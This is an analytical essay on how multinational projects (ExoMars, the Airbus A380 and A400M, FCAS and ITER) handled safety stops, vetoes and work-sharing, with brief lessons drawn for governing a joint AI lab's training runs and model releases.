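ESA and Roscosmos kept working towards a launch in July 2020. In May 2019 both of the rover mission's main parachutes, 15 and 35 metres across, tore in a high-altitude test in Sweden. The larger one tore again in August. Engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory helped trace the damage to the parachutes' extraction from their bags, and six ground tests of that step then went well.

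Two high-altitude tests remained, this time in Oregon. They slipped from December and February to the end of March, partly because other work took priority at the American test site. According to ESA's *ExoMars parachute progress*, both had to succeed before a qualification review at the end of April for the mission to meet the launch window that opened on 26 July. On 15 January Jan Wörner, ESA's Director General, was still saying that the parachutes were no obstacle.

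Staff from the two agencies reviewed the whole project in late January. According to ESA's *Call for Media* (2020), Wörner and Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, received a preliminary assessment on 3 February and told their inspectors general and programme chiefs to list everything that still had to happen before anyone could authorise a launch. On 12 March, 38 days after the preliminary assessment and four and a half months before the launch window, the two men met by video and agreed to postpone the launch until 2022.

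By then the parachutes were only part of the problem. The Space Review's *Mars in limbo* (2020) reports that four electronics boxes needed replacing, which had delayed the software and left too little time to test it fully. Wörner said the agencies could still launch, but only by skipping tests. He refused to do that, citing Schiaparelli and Beagle 2, a British-built lander lost in 2003.

The launch window encouraged shortcuts before Schiaparelli, but in 2020 it forced the agencies to admit that they were not ready. A fixed date can force a decision without ensuring that it is a good one. Schiaparelli's crash is the obvious explanation for the change, and Wörner's own account supports it, although he was defending an awkward decision in public at the time.

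The pandemic makes it harder to tell how far technical problems caused the delay. Rogozin's statement cited travel restrictions as one reason. Wörner said that they mattered but were not the only reason, and that he didn't know whether the launch would have gone ahead without them. Spoto's account points to the technical problems. He said the team had kept pushing for a 2020 launch until about a month before the announcement, which means it changed its mind in mid-February, before most of Europe's travel restrictions.

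Later tests suggest that the agencies were right to wait. The first Oregon test was delayed until 9 November 2020 by the pandemic, forest fires and wind. ESA's *ExoMars parachute testing moves forward* describes four tears in the smaller main parachute and one in the larger. The test vehicle still landed safely, so a rover launched in July might have survived, but the agencies would have sent it to Mars with parachutes that still tore.

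ESA's *ExoMars to take off for the Red Planet in 2022* (2020) describes the postponement as an agreement between the two agency heads, which suggests that member states did not have to vote on it. Each agency also had a practical veto, because neither could fly without the other's hardware. The default favoured caution, since the spacecraft would stay on the ground until both agencies authorised a launch.

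Money was less of an obstacle to the delay than it might have been. ESA did not yet know what the delay would cost, but ministers had approved a reserve for risks in the Mars programme a few months earlier, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia/ESA Delay ExoMars 2020 to 2022* (2020) reports that the reserve would cover it. Wörner could therefore postpone the mission without first asking 22 governments for more money. A joint AI lab could copy this cheaply by setting aside money, before a training run begins, to cover the cost of leaving computers idle. Otherwise a director who wanted to pause the run might have to win a funding vote first.

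### March 2022: a finished spacecraft and no partner

Two years later, the rocket, carrier module, descent module and rover had all passed their flight readiness reviews, according to ESA (2022), and the launch was due in September.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. ESA's first response, *Crisis in Ukraine* (2022), emphasised that space cooperation had survived earlier crises. By 28 February ESA was calling a 2022 launch "very unlikely" because of sanctions and the wider situation, and was preparing a formal decision for its member states.

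The Council met in Paris on 16 and 17 March, three weeks after the invasion. ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022) records that the Council unanimously acknowledged that launching with Roscosmos in 2022 was impossible and told the Director General, by then Josef Aschbacher, to suspend the cooperation. To continue the mission without Roscosmos, it also authorised a quick industrial study of other ways to fly the rover.

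ESA's twenty-two member governments had taken three weeks to agree to stop, whereas ELDO's Council had spent more than ten months failing to decide what to do about Europa. Requiring unanimity evidently doesn't prevent a quick decision when everyone wants the same thing. But this was an easy test of the rule, because ESA's members had already imposed sanctions on Russia and their delegates were largely confirming what their governments had decided. Even if one delegate had objected, the sanctions would still have been an obstacle to a launch. Roscosmos, the partner with most reason to object, had no seat on ESA's Council.

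A disagreement about a dangerous AI model would probably be different. Some governments might doubt the test result, or expect to gain more than the others from finishing the model, and sanctions would not have already settled the matter for them. The 2022 vote is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly a divided board would act.

The 2022 postponement was caused by the breakdown of the partnership rather than by safety concerns. In 2020 both partners wanted to fly, but the engineers still had tests to finish, and the next launch window gave them a date for trying again. By 2022 the tests were done, and no further engineering on the existing spacecraft would have restored the partnership. A joint lab could face a similar stop if the country hosting its computers fell out with the other members, however safe the model was.

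### Replacing the Russian parts

ESA had already spent about €1.3 billion on ExoMars, including the orbiter, according to Space.com's *Europe to ask for homegrown lander for troubled ExoMars rover*. SpaceNews put the cost of replacing the Russian components at €700 million, more than half that amount. In November 2022 ministers approved €360 million to rebuild the landing system, as Space.com's *Europe's record-breaking space budget to save beleaguered ExoMars rover* reports. The plan also needed help from NASA, which had not yet formally agreed.

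The replacements came slowly. ESA gave Thales Alenia Space a €522 million contract in April 2024 to restart the work, and in March 2025 Airbus won the contract to build a new landing platform. The United States agreed to supply radioisotope heaters, which use radioactive decay to keep equipment warm. The technical postponement in 2020 had delayed the launch by about two years, and the later political one delayed it by about six.

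In November 2025 ministers funded the mission for a launch in 2028 (ESA, 2025). The date had not changed by October 2026, when Sky TG24's *Exomars, ritorno sul Pianeta Rosso* (2026) reported that the launch was two years away. By then engineers had spent two months rehearsing the rover's first drive with a full-size twin, which rolled off a landing platform more than 20 times (ESA, *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive*, 2026).

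In April 2026 NASA and SpaceX signed a contract to launch the rover on a Falcon Heavy no earlier than late 2028 (Wicho, 2026, *Un Falcon Heavy lanzará el rover europeo Rosalind Franklin hacia Marte*). It is the fourth rocket chosen for the mission, and the Trump administration had earlier tried to drop the American commitment to provide one. The mission no longer depends on Russia, but the United States can still prevent the launch, even though it has no vote in ESA's Council.

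## Airbus, the A380's wiring and the A400M's engines

Neither partner in ExoMars could fly without the other's hardware, and Airbus has built airliners in much the same way for half a century. Factories in France, Germany, Britain and Spain each make a section of every aircraft. But Airbus is a company with shareholders and customers, and in 2013 the governments behind it gave up most of their formal power over its decisions. Its troubles with the A380 airliner and the A400M military transport began before then, and an A400M crashed in 2015.

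### A consortium of national firms

Airbus began in the late 1960s as a British, French and German plan for a wide-bodied airliner. At the end of 1968 the team shrank the design and dropped the planned new Rolls-Royce engine. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the British government then withdrew, the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor, and the French and German governments agreed to split the costs. The consortium was formally established in 1970. Spain's CASA joined soon afterwards, and British Aerospace joined at the end of the 1970s.

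Until 2001 Airbus was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets separate firms run a business together without merging. Airbus sold the aircraft, but the national firms owned the factories and employed most of the engineers. Each firm was both a part-owner of Airbus and a supplier to it, which gave it an incentive to overcharge. A firm with a 20% stake that charged €10 million too much for its section would collect the whole €10 million as a supplier and lose only €2 million as an owner.

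The French, German and Spanish partners merged into one company, EADS, in July 2000. Airbus became an ordinary company in May 2001 (French senators Masseret and Gautier, 2009, *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M*). EADS owned 80% of it and Britain's BAE Systems the rest.

After the merger, the factories had new owners but kept making the same parts. For the A380, France would build the noses, Germany the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails. Hamburg filled in part of the River Elbe to expand its plant, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), and French taxpayers paid to widen roads and bridges so that wings from Wales could reach Toulouse. Airbus had no treaty fixing these shares and no return coefficient like ESA's. The shares rested on custom, public money already spent and jobs that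 no government wanted to lose, which probably made them as hard to change as shares fixed by treaty.

### Why the A380's wires did not fit

An A380 has about 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors. Engineers planned their routes in a digital mock-up, a shared computer model of the whole aircraft, to check whether each bundle of cables would fit before anyone cut it. This works only if the model is accurate. If a real bundle is thicker than the one in the model, it cannot follow a tight bend and must take a longer route, and a detour of a few centimetres leaves every wire in it too short.

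Noël Forgeard, then the head of Airbus, asked engineers in all the countries to use the same design program, Catia 5. The German engineers resisted and kept using Catia 4. Shelley writes in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that the Spanish offices also used the older version, while the French and British used the newer one, and that Hamburg's engineers could not add their wiring changes to the common mock-up in France. Tom Williams, who took charge of production in 2006, told The Seattle Times that the Germans had entered their work in ways that distorted the results, and said, "We were just storing up a long-term problem."

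The poor compatibility between Catia 4 and Catia 5 is a better explanation than the newspaper's, which blames Catia 4 for producing only two-dimensional images. Catia could model objects in three dimensions long before version 5.

The trouble surfaced after production began in mid-2004. Some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend as they did in the design model. Airbus played this down for two years. By late 2006 nearly 3,000 visiting workers, including more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg, were in Toulouse trying to fix it. Many of the wires ran behind air-conditioning ducts, and the workers had to enter every change in both the production records and the model.

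Another 20 or so assembled aircraft had to fly from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers ripped out the ill-fitting wiring and replaced it by hand. CNNMoney's *Big plane, big problems (cont.)* (2007) reports that software allowing the two sites to work together was not due until the end of 2008.

The first A380 reached Singapore Airlines in October 2007, about two years late. Airbus had hoped to build four a month by 2010, but in late 2006 it expected to deliver one aircraft in 2007 and 13 in 2008. FedEx cancelled its order and turned to Boeing, and Emirates, the largest customer, told Wings that it was reviewing all its options. The backlog cost EADS about €5 billion in profits, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*.

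Nobody seriously disputes that the offices used mismatched software, but why they did is less certain. Christian Streiff, an outsider who ran Airbus for about three months in 2006, partly blamed the company's incomplete integration. Some analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* thought cultural differences and the division of work might have contributed. Nicola (2006), in *Airbus Sinks Into Chaos*, went further and blamed the splitting of production to satisfy political interests.

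Andreas Fehring, who helped direct the recovery, told Kingsley-Jones that tests and customers' requests had produced many more changes than Airbus expected, while it was customising aircraft and trying to speed up production. As a result, he said, work that belonged at an earlier stage ended up on the final assembly line. An aircraft maker with all its factories in one country could have made the same mistake.

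By the time production started, Airbus had been a single company for three years, and its chief executive had, on paper, the authority over engineers that ELDO's secretariat had lacked. He asked for common software and still did not get it. Likewise, a joint AI lab's charter could give its director full technical authority, and a national team could still keep its own testing software because the team's salaries and future depend on its home institution.

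National shares may also have discouraged people from reporting the problem. Jean-François Knepper, a French union leader, said the Germans had hidden it for as long as they could to save German jobs. He wanted the coming cuts to fall on Germany, so his word alone is poor evidence, and no inquiry established that he was right. But the incentive he described is real, because a site that holds work by national agreement risks losing it if it admits that it cannot do the job.

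Streiff seriously considered shutting down the A380 line. John Leahy, the head of sales, argued that restarting it might take two years, by which time many of the 166 firm orders would be gone. Airbus kept the line open. This was a commercial decision, since no A380 could carry passengers until regulators certified it, which they did in December 2006. Someone could make Leahy's argument against pausing a training run.

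Airbus also kept the division of work. It built a fuselage in Hamburg, sent it to Toulouse for its wings and flew the aircraft back to Hamburg for its cabin and paint, which its officials admitted was hard to defend on industrial grounds. Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, thought that a reorganised Airbus could build aircraft 20% to 30% more cheaply. But when the head of the German works council asked Streiff's successor, Louis Gallois, for assurances, Gallois replied, "I know what it would mean to take something from Hamburg", which the works council head took as a promise.

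### Fewer national vetoes

The A380 crisis coincided with a fight for control of EADS, which had a French and a German chairman and a French and a German chief executive. In July 2007 the company made Gallois its only chief executive and Rüdiger Grube, a German, its only chairman. Tom Enders, the German who had been co-chief executive with Gallois, took over Airbus. This ended the double chain of command, but the shareholders still balanced the posts by nationality.

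The owners kept their rights for longer. When Masseret and Gautier wrote their report, a shareholders' pact covered 53% of EADS, according to their chart of the company's ownership.

| Shareholder in the pact | Stake in EADS | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sogeade | 25% | French state (60%) and the Lagardère group (40%) |
| Dasa | 22.5% | The German carmaker Daimler |
| SEPI | 5.49% | Spanish state |

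The French state held 15% of EADS through Sogeade. The pact let the French and German sides each block major decisions. Germany's government held no shares itself but still had a good deal of influence. In October 2012 EADS and BAE Systems dropped a planned merger because the governments involved could not agree on it, and most accounts blamed Berlin.

A new agreement replaced the pact in 2013. Germany became a direct shareholder, and the three states agreed to keep their combined stake below 30%. They gave up the power to appoint directors and to veto ordinary business decisions, although France and Germany kept special rights over some sensitive military work.

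Airbus then made decisions that its state shareholders are unlikely to have liked. In December 2013 it announced 5,800 job cuts in its defence and space business, many of them in Germany. In February 2019 it ended the A380 programme after Emirates cut its order. This fits the idea that managers find it easier to stop something when no government can veto the decision. The evidence is weak, however, because the A380 had so few buyers left by 2019 that a board on which governments held vetoes might have stopped it too. The same countries also kept making the same sections of Airbus's other aircraft.

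In a joint AI lab, such a reform would make it easier to pause a training run, but also to release a model over a government's well-founded objections.

The 2013 agreement also left one source of state power alone. Governments buy military aircraft, and a customer can refuse to pay.

### Choosing an engine for the A400M

Seven countries ordered the A400M, which carries troops and vehicles and can land on rough airstrips. Their original plan, set out in a statement of principles approved in 1997, was for a single manufacturer to choose its suppliers by competition, on quality and price. Each country's share of the work would reflect its share of the orders only where this did not harm the project as a whole.

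The final contract, signed in May 2003, had a clause on "work allocation" rather than *juste retour*. The effect was the same, at least for the airframe, according to AIN's *How Europe’s A400M airlifter failed to take off*. Germany, which had ordered 60 of the 180 aircraft, took overall responsibility for the fuselage. Britain took the wings and Spain the final assembly. The states managed the contract through OCCAR, a joint procurement agency, where any decision affecting the programme's cost had to be unanimous.

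The engine was already contentious in 1999, when Airbus's military subsidiary had two European designs to choose from, one led by the French firm Snecma and Germany's MTU, the other by BMW Rolls-Royce. The subsidiary put off the decision. Doyle reported that it did so under political pressure for a joint European engine, because picking either team would have shut out engine firms from some of the countries buying the aircraft. Britain's defence ministry said Airbus had given it "purely commercial reasons" for the delay.

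The rivals combined, though they wanted different designs. Rolls-Royce wanted an engine with three shafts, and Snecma wanted to keep the two-shaft core of its engine for France's Rafale fighter. In mid-2000 they settled on a heavily modified version of Snecma's core that would use three-shaft technology. The enlarged team agreed in September to submit a joint bid, which Airbus accepted. When the partners set up a joint company in June 2001, MTU, Rolls-Royce and Snecma took 24.8% each, Spain's ITP 13.6%, Italy's FiatAvio 8% and Belgium's Techspace Aero 4%.

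Within months the new company admitted that its engine would miss its targets for both weight and fuel consumption, according to FlightGlobal. The compromise over the core may have been to blame, but FlightGlobal doesn't establish that. AIN reports that Airbus had also raised the power it wanted from 9,000 to nearly 11,000 horsepower, which would strain any design that started from an existing core.

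Airbus Military then rejected the engine and asked for new bids, whereas ELDO's secretariat could never reject a part. The engine had failed to meet numerical requirements set in advance, so the governments had little room to argue that it was good enough. Thresholds for dangerous abilities could limit such arguments in a joint AI lab too, although an engine's weight is much easier to measure than what a model can do.

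Pratt & Whitney Canada entered the second competition with a turboprop called the PW180. The Europeans regrouped as Europrop International (EPI), owned by Rolls-Royce, Snecma, MTU and ITP, and offered an entirely new three-shaft engine, the TP400. In July 2002 a British defence minister, Lewis Moonie, told Parliament that Airbus Military was free to choose the engine on performance and cost (Hansard, 2002).

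By the end of April 2003 Forgeard had told reporters, "As of today Pratt and Whitney is the winner without doubt," though he added that a much lower offer from the Europeans could change his mind. Flight International reported that members of the German parliament said they would not support funding the aircraft if Pratt and Whitney's Canadian engine won. The threat was serious because an earlier contract had already lapsed when the German parliament did not approve it, and Germany had then cut its order by 13 aircraft.

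EPI received extra time and cut its price. On 6 May, EADS's directors unanimously chose the TP400. The contract was worth about €3 billion, according to DW's *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own* (2003).

Pratt & Whitney's first bid was almost 20% lower than EPI's, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how large the gap was at the end. AFP's *EADS backs European supplier for Airbus military plane* (2003) cites two French newspapers, one reporting that EPI cut its price by 20% and the other by 10%. If, for example, EPI first asked for €100 million and Pratt & Whitney for €80 million, a 20% cut would have matched Pratt & Whitney's price. A 10% cut would have left EPI's price at €90 million, 12.5% higher than Pratt & Whitney's.

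After Pratt & Whitney lost the engine contract, its president, Louis Chenevert, told FlightGlobal that "politics took over." Members of the US Congress made the same complaint, and reports at the time described strong pressure from European governments led by France, which owned Snecma. France's defence ministry denied any political interference and said Airbus should be the main judge of the bids. Airbus Military's *A400M Engine Decision* (2003) attributed the choice to an exhaustive evaluation and stated that the TP400 fully met the specification.

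All of these people had something to gain from their version. Forgeard's remarks are more useful because they did not help his own side. He said that EPI had received more time because the contract had a strong "political dimension". Masseret and Gautier, writing six years later for the French Senate, say that Airbus's managers had first preferred Pratt & Whitney, and that a European consortium was what the states' political authorities wanted. EPI almost certainly got its second chance for political reasons. Whether those reasons also decided the result depends on how far the price fell.

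It is also unclear whether the Canadian engine would have been better or safer. No Western turboprop was powerful enough, so Pratt & Whitney, too, would have had to develop one from scratch.

### Control software in three companies' hands

EPI's members divided work on the TP400 engine among themselves, including its digital control system, which converts the pilot's request for power into commands for the engine. Rolls-Royce was responsible for the rules that the system follows, Snecma for the main computer and MTU for the software on it. Unusually, the system also had to control the propeller. Its software had about 275,000 instructions, roughly three times as many as the equivalent on the A380.

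The engine had done well in 2,500 hours of ground tests, according to Safran, Snecma's parent company, but paperwork for the software held up certification. Civil rules required EPI to document how it had developed the code, and in October 2008 it told Airbus Military that certification would have to wait until June 2009. AIN reports that in May 2009 EPI admitted it had made no provision for civil certification of the system, although Airbus Military had been promising a civil-certified aircraft since 2000.

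Neither AIN nor the senators establish that each company thought one of the others was dealing with the requirement, and a single company could have overlooked it too. Still, a lab that splits a safety evaluation between countries should expect trouble with records as well as tests. If nobody can show which version of a model a national team examined, and how, the result is of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

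Masseret and Gautier thought the causes of the A400M's delays were too entangled to apportion blame neatly. They list the plain application of *juste retour*, poor coordination inside EPI, the lack of a lead state and OCCAR's limited power to make decisions. Other causes they list have little to do with national shares. EADS had underestimated the job and promised a new aircraft with a new engine and new electronics, quickly and at a low price, while the A380 was taking up Airbus's attention. The senators recommended giving up *juste retour*, but they thought critics had made too much of the governments' preference for a European engine.

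The A400M first flew in December 2009, and France received the first production aircraft in 2013, about four years late. Selinger reports in *Airbus takes another A400M charge* that EADS, now called Airbus, took charges of about €6.7 billion on the programme between 2014 and 2022.

### The crash at Seville

On 9 May 2015 a new A400M, due for delivery to Turkey, took off from Seville on a test flight with six Airbus employees on board. Three of its four engines stopped responding within minutes. The aircraft crashed in a field about 1.6 km from the airport, killing four of the crew.

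Spanish military investigators finished their confidential report in 2017. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) drew on extracts that Reuters had seen and on three people familiar with the inquiry.

Each engine's control computer needs calibration data specific to that engine to convert sensor readings into a measure of the power being produced. When Airbus workers first tried to install engine software while the aircraft was on the ground, the installation failed and wiped this data for three engines. They then loaded the software again, but this did not restore the missing files.

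No alert warned the crew before take-off, so the first sign of a problem was the eng
failure itself. In the air, the three computers could not regulate the power and froze it at maximum, which tended to make the aircraft climb and accelerate. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust. The three engines dropped to idle and stayed there despite the crew's attempts to regain power, according to Airbus's account in Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M*.

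Some experts later suggested that the pilots could have ignored the controllers and climbed to a safer height before adjusting the power. Investigators found that the pilots had no training for this situation and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help them.

EPI had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency of a similar risk in October 2014. It said that mistakes during software installation could erase engine data, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators judged the response inadequate and thought the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process. In fairness to Airbus, EPI had warned about human error, whereas the investigators attributed the loss of data in Seville to a technical fault. But in both cases the danger was that an aircraft would take off without data it needed, and a check for missing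 files would have caught either problem.

Airbus and EPI disagreed over who should have installed the software. EPI said its own staff should have done it with EPI's equipment, because civil rules gave it authority over the installation. Airbus said military rules gave it that authority. It also said the engine software did not meet its specification, which EPI denied. Spanish officials sided with Airbus on the grounds that the Seville assembly line is a defence facility. DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015) reported that, shortly after the crash, an Airbus executive had conceded a serious quality problem in final assembly.

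Work-share is not identified as a cause in any of the published findings. Governments had pushed for a shared European engine, three companies in three countries had divided the control system, and Spain had the assembly line because it was buying the aircraft, but these facts do not show that work-share caused the problems. Any aircraft maker and engine supplier could have the same argument over installation. The confusion over civil and military rules came from certifying a military aircraft to civil standards, which the customers could have asked of a purely national project.

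The better-supported lesson is that the default should be to stop when data are missing. Nothing kept the A400M on the ground without its engine data. If the engines had been designed not to start until the computers confirmed that their data were complete, the faulty installation would have delayed the flight by an afternoon. A lab faces the same choice when an evaluation crashes halfway or a national team sends no result. It can treat a missing result as a pass, or hold the model back until someone reports that the test ran properly.

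After the crash, each country decided for itself whether to keep flying. Spain, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia grounded their A400Ms, while France kept up its most urgent flights, DW reported. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told every operator to check the engine control units. None of these steps required a vote. Letting each country decide was reasonable for aircraft, because most of the danger falls on whoever is flying them. It would work less well for a model whose weights several governments held, because one careless government could put all the others at risk.

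### FCAS after the break-up

A dispute between companies has since ended an even more ambitious joint aircraft project. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), launched in 2017, was to include a fighter to replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain fly. France and Germany abandoned the fighter on 8 June 2026 because Dassault, for France, and Airbus, for Germany and Spain, could not agree on how to build it, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Dassault's head had opposed managing it jointly. The governments meant to keep the part of FCAS that links aircraft and drones in a network. That same week, Airbus and seven other firms, most of them German, prepared to form a consortium to build a fighter, according to SpaceWar's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. But Germany's defence minister, Boris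 Pistorius, has said that German industry cannot manage such a project alone. He expects to choose by the end of March 2027 between GCAP, the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, and a project led by Airbus with other European partners, according to the news agency report *Pistorius* (2026). Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026) says a paper from his ministry reportedly recommends working with Sweden and Spain instead of Britain. Work-share is already an issue in GCAP. Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Italy's defence minister wanted to admit Germany only as an observer, with no role in the design, and that Rome and Tokyo feared delays and less work for their own industries. Italy denied this and called observer status a first step towards full membership.

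## ITER, where the host country's regulator stopped assembly

When an A400M crashed in 2015, each country that flew the aircraft decided for itself whether to ground it. The seven members of ITER, a fusion reactor being built in southern France, gave up that kind of freedom before construction began, when they agreed by treaty that the project would obey French safety law. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start joining the pieces of its reactor vessel, and the members had no vote that could overrule it.

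### A reactor that members pay for in parts

ITER is an experiment to find out whether fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could become a practical source of power. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas at more than 100 million °C away from the walls. Its designers want it to produce at least 500 megawatts of fusion power for more than six minutes, ten times the power used to heat the gas. France regulates ITER as a nuclear installation because the fuel includes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the reaction produces neutrons that gradually make the surrounding steel radioactive.

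According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), the European Union bears 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear 9.1% each. Members contribute mostly in kind, with buildings, magnets, pumps and sections of the reactor. Each member's domestic agency, which has its own staff and budget, signs the contracts with manufacturers. The ITER Organization, the central body of about 1,300 employees, specifies the parts, receives them, assembles them and must show that they work.

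ITER's total cost is uncertain because its members pay by supplying components. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) reports that nobody has compiled an official estimate, because the members account for their contributions differently. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the cost at $65 billion if all the work took place in the United States. Scaling up the EU's estimate of its own share gives roughly €40 billion for the whole project.

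In-kind contributions also weaken the ITER Organization's position as a buyer. A customer can normally refuse to pay for an unsatisfactory part, but the ITER Organization does not pay the manufacturers of parts that members contribute in kind. It can reject a part, but the member's agency then has to find money to repair or replace it while the rest of the project waits. The ITER Organization therefore has a reason to accept parts that are nearly right, although this is an inference from its incentives and no inquiry has documented it.

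### What the treaty says about votes and safety

The members signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006, and its full text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Under Article 6, the Council, where every member has a seat, needs unanimity for its largest decisions. On everything else, members must use "their best efforts to achieve consensus" and hold a weighted vote if they fail.

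| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Appointing the Director-General; management structure; total budget; cost shares; new members; recommending treaty amendments; using necessary powers that the treaty does not list | All seven members |
| Annual programme and budget; senior staff | Consensus, or failing that a weighted vote |
| Moving a part from one member's share of the work to another's | Consensus or a weighted vote, plus the consent of the members concerned |
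| Matters of safety and licensing under Article 14, where they do not already need unanimity | Consensus or a weighted vote, plus the agreement of Euratom |

The treaty names Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, as the Host Party and France only as the Host State. Council decisions on safety and licensing "shall require the concurrence of the Host Party", so Euratom has a veto in the Council but France has no separate one, even though the reactor is on French soil. Euratom's veto matters because the other six members together contribute about 55%. The treaty does not settle what majority the annual budget needs. If the Council's rules of procedure required only a simple majority, those six could outvote Euratom on the budget but not on safety.

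France's real power comes from Article 14 of the treaty, which says the ITER Organization "shall observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" on public and occupational health, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. The organization's diplomatic immunities do not reduce this duty. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but the treaty makes an exception for Article 14. Removing the article would require every member to recommend the change and then ratify it.

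The Council may still have to decide whether to fund a safety repair. A weighted vote can approve a repair that fits within the annual budget, but one that exceeds the total budget needs the agreement of all seven members.

The rule on reassigning parts between members has a similar effect. If a member does poor work, the Council cannot give the work to somebody else without that member's agreement. The treaty also has no article on expelling a member. Russia lost its part in ExoMars in 2022, but it is still a member of ITER and still makes some of the upper ports for the ITER vessel. ITER's inspectors examined that work remotely in July 2025. They also audited the European and Indian agencies remotely that year, so the war in Ukraine may not be why they inspected the Russian work that way.

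The host country's law is not always the strictest. ITER originally planned to line its vessel with 12 tons of beryllium, a toxic metal. Kathryn Creek, a beryllium specialist who had left the project, told Physics Today that France allowed workers ten times as much exposure as the US and EU standard. She said managers had pressed her to weaken her recommendations. Her husband, Robert Winkel, ITER's beryllium expert, resigned in March 2022 and said supervisors had ignored his recommendations. Alain Bécoulet, the head of engineering, replied that a sealed nuclear machine would protect people from beryllium as well as from radiation, but he called the original choice of the metal "nonsense". ITER has since replaced the beryllium with tungsten.

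### The 2013 assessment and a stronger Director-General

Article 18 requires an independent assessor to examine ITER's management every two years and to report only to the Council, which also decides what the assessor examines. Science (2014) reports that the first two assessments were critical. The third, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, in 2013, was far harsher, and someone leaked its summary to the New Yorker. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, his team warned that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control."

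Madia's team made 11 recommendations, including that the Council replace the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, and cut the number of senior managers by at least half. The team also called for a realistic schedule, stronger systems engineering, less bureaucracy and a "nuclear safety culture", according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research. The summary described an organisation that behaved more like a research institute than a construction project, with long debates that delayed decisions.

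Robert Iotti, the Council's chairman, said the members were carrying out all 11 recommendations. They may have acted partly because members of the US Congress were pressing at the same time for the United States to leave ITER, which would have taken away its 9.1% share of the project. Two earlier critical reports had not received the same attention.

The Director-General already had considerable authority on paper. Article 7 makes him responsible for safety and for the "quality and fitness" of components. But the domestic agencies held the contracts and most of the money, so he was responsible for parts they had ordered. ELDO's secretariat had been in much the same position with the Europa rocket.

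Bernard Bigot, who took over in 2015, wrote in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that he had accepted the job on condition that it came with "full authority over the whole project". The domestic agencies remained legally separate, but he gave them equal standing with the central team's departments, and managers from both met at least monthly on a new executive board. He still had to get suppliers in Korea, India and China to meet common standards. He told Physics Today that this was much more challenging than the task at CERN, whose members were all European (*New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*).

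The reform gave Bigot more control over the schedule and over disputes with the agencies. It did not settle the issue of safety culture, which Madia's team had raised and the French regulator raised again nine years later.

### Vessel sectors that were the wrong shape

The vacuum vessel is the doughnut-shaped, double-walled steel chamber in which fusion will take place, and the first barrier that keeps radioactive material in. It consists of nine sectors, each covering 40 degrees of the ring and weighing about 440 tonnes. Europe had five to build and South Korea four, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*. Workers at ITER wrap each sector in a thermal shield and attach two magnet coils to make a module of about 1,200 tonnes, which a crane lowers into the reactor pit. Once neighbouring modules are in place, automated tools are supposed to weld the sectors together.

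Bécoulet said the sectors must fit "to a fraction of a millimeter", but the first ones did not. Each sector consists of four segments, and the heat from welding them together bent the outer shell beyond the permitted limit in several places. This changed the shape of the edges where one sector meets the next. The tools for welding the sectors together were custom-built for edges of the right shape, so they might not reach the joint or work properly there.

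Physics Today reported in May 2022 that the first two sectors had been damaged on the way from South Korea. The ITER Organization's *Key components to be repaired* attributes the problem to welding instead. That explanation is more convincing because the edges of European sectors also needed repair, and workers corrected some of them before the sectors left the factory.

It is also hard to blame the division of work, because manufacturers on two continents had the same trouble making this difficult object. One factory making all nine might have learned from its first attempt, but it would have started with the same problem.

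ITER took delivery of sectors that were out of tolerance, and then installed one. Under Article 7, the Director-General ensures that components are fit for use and accepts completed work, so his office was responsible for the decision. Neither ITER's account of the repairs nor the regulator's report on 2022 names anyone who approved the deviations.

In *The next step in ITER licensing* (2022), Gilles Perrier, then ITER's head of safety and quality, called the deviations "limited" and said they required adjustments to the robotic welding procedure. In other words, the project meant to adapt the tools to the sectors instead of correcting the sectors. Engineers often do this, and ITER says it handles deviations from design daily. The project was also aiming to produce its first plasma in 2025, and rejecting a sector would have delayed it by months. The schedule probably played some part in the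 decision, though ITER has not said so.

The regulator, ASN, was more critical. After its 2022 inspections, it reported "a lack of safety culture in the handling of certain manufacturing deviations" and gave the vessel sectors as its example.

### The hold point

France authorised ITER in November 2012 based on its design. On 12 November 2013, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), the French nuclear regulator, issued technical requirements that included several hold points. One covered the assembly of the reactor inside the cryostat, the vacuum container that surrounds the vessel and its magnets. Perrier describes this hold point as a ban on welding the first two sectors together, a step that ITER considers irreversible. Releasing a model's weights would be similarly irreversible for a joint AI lab.

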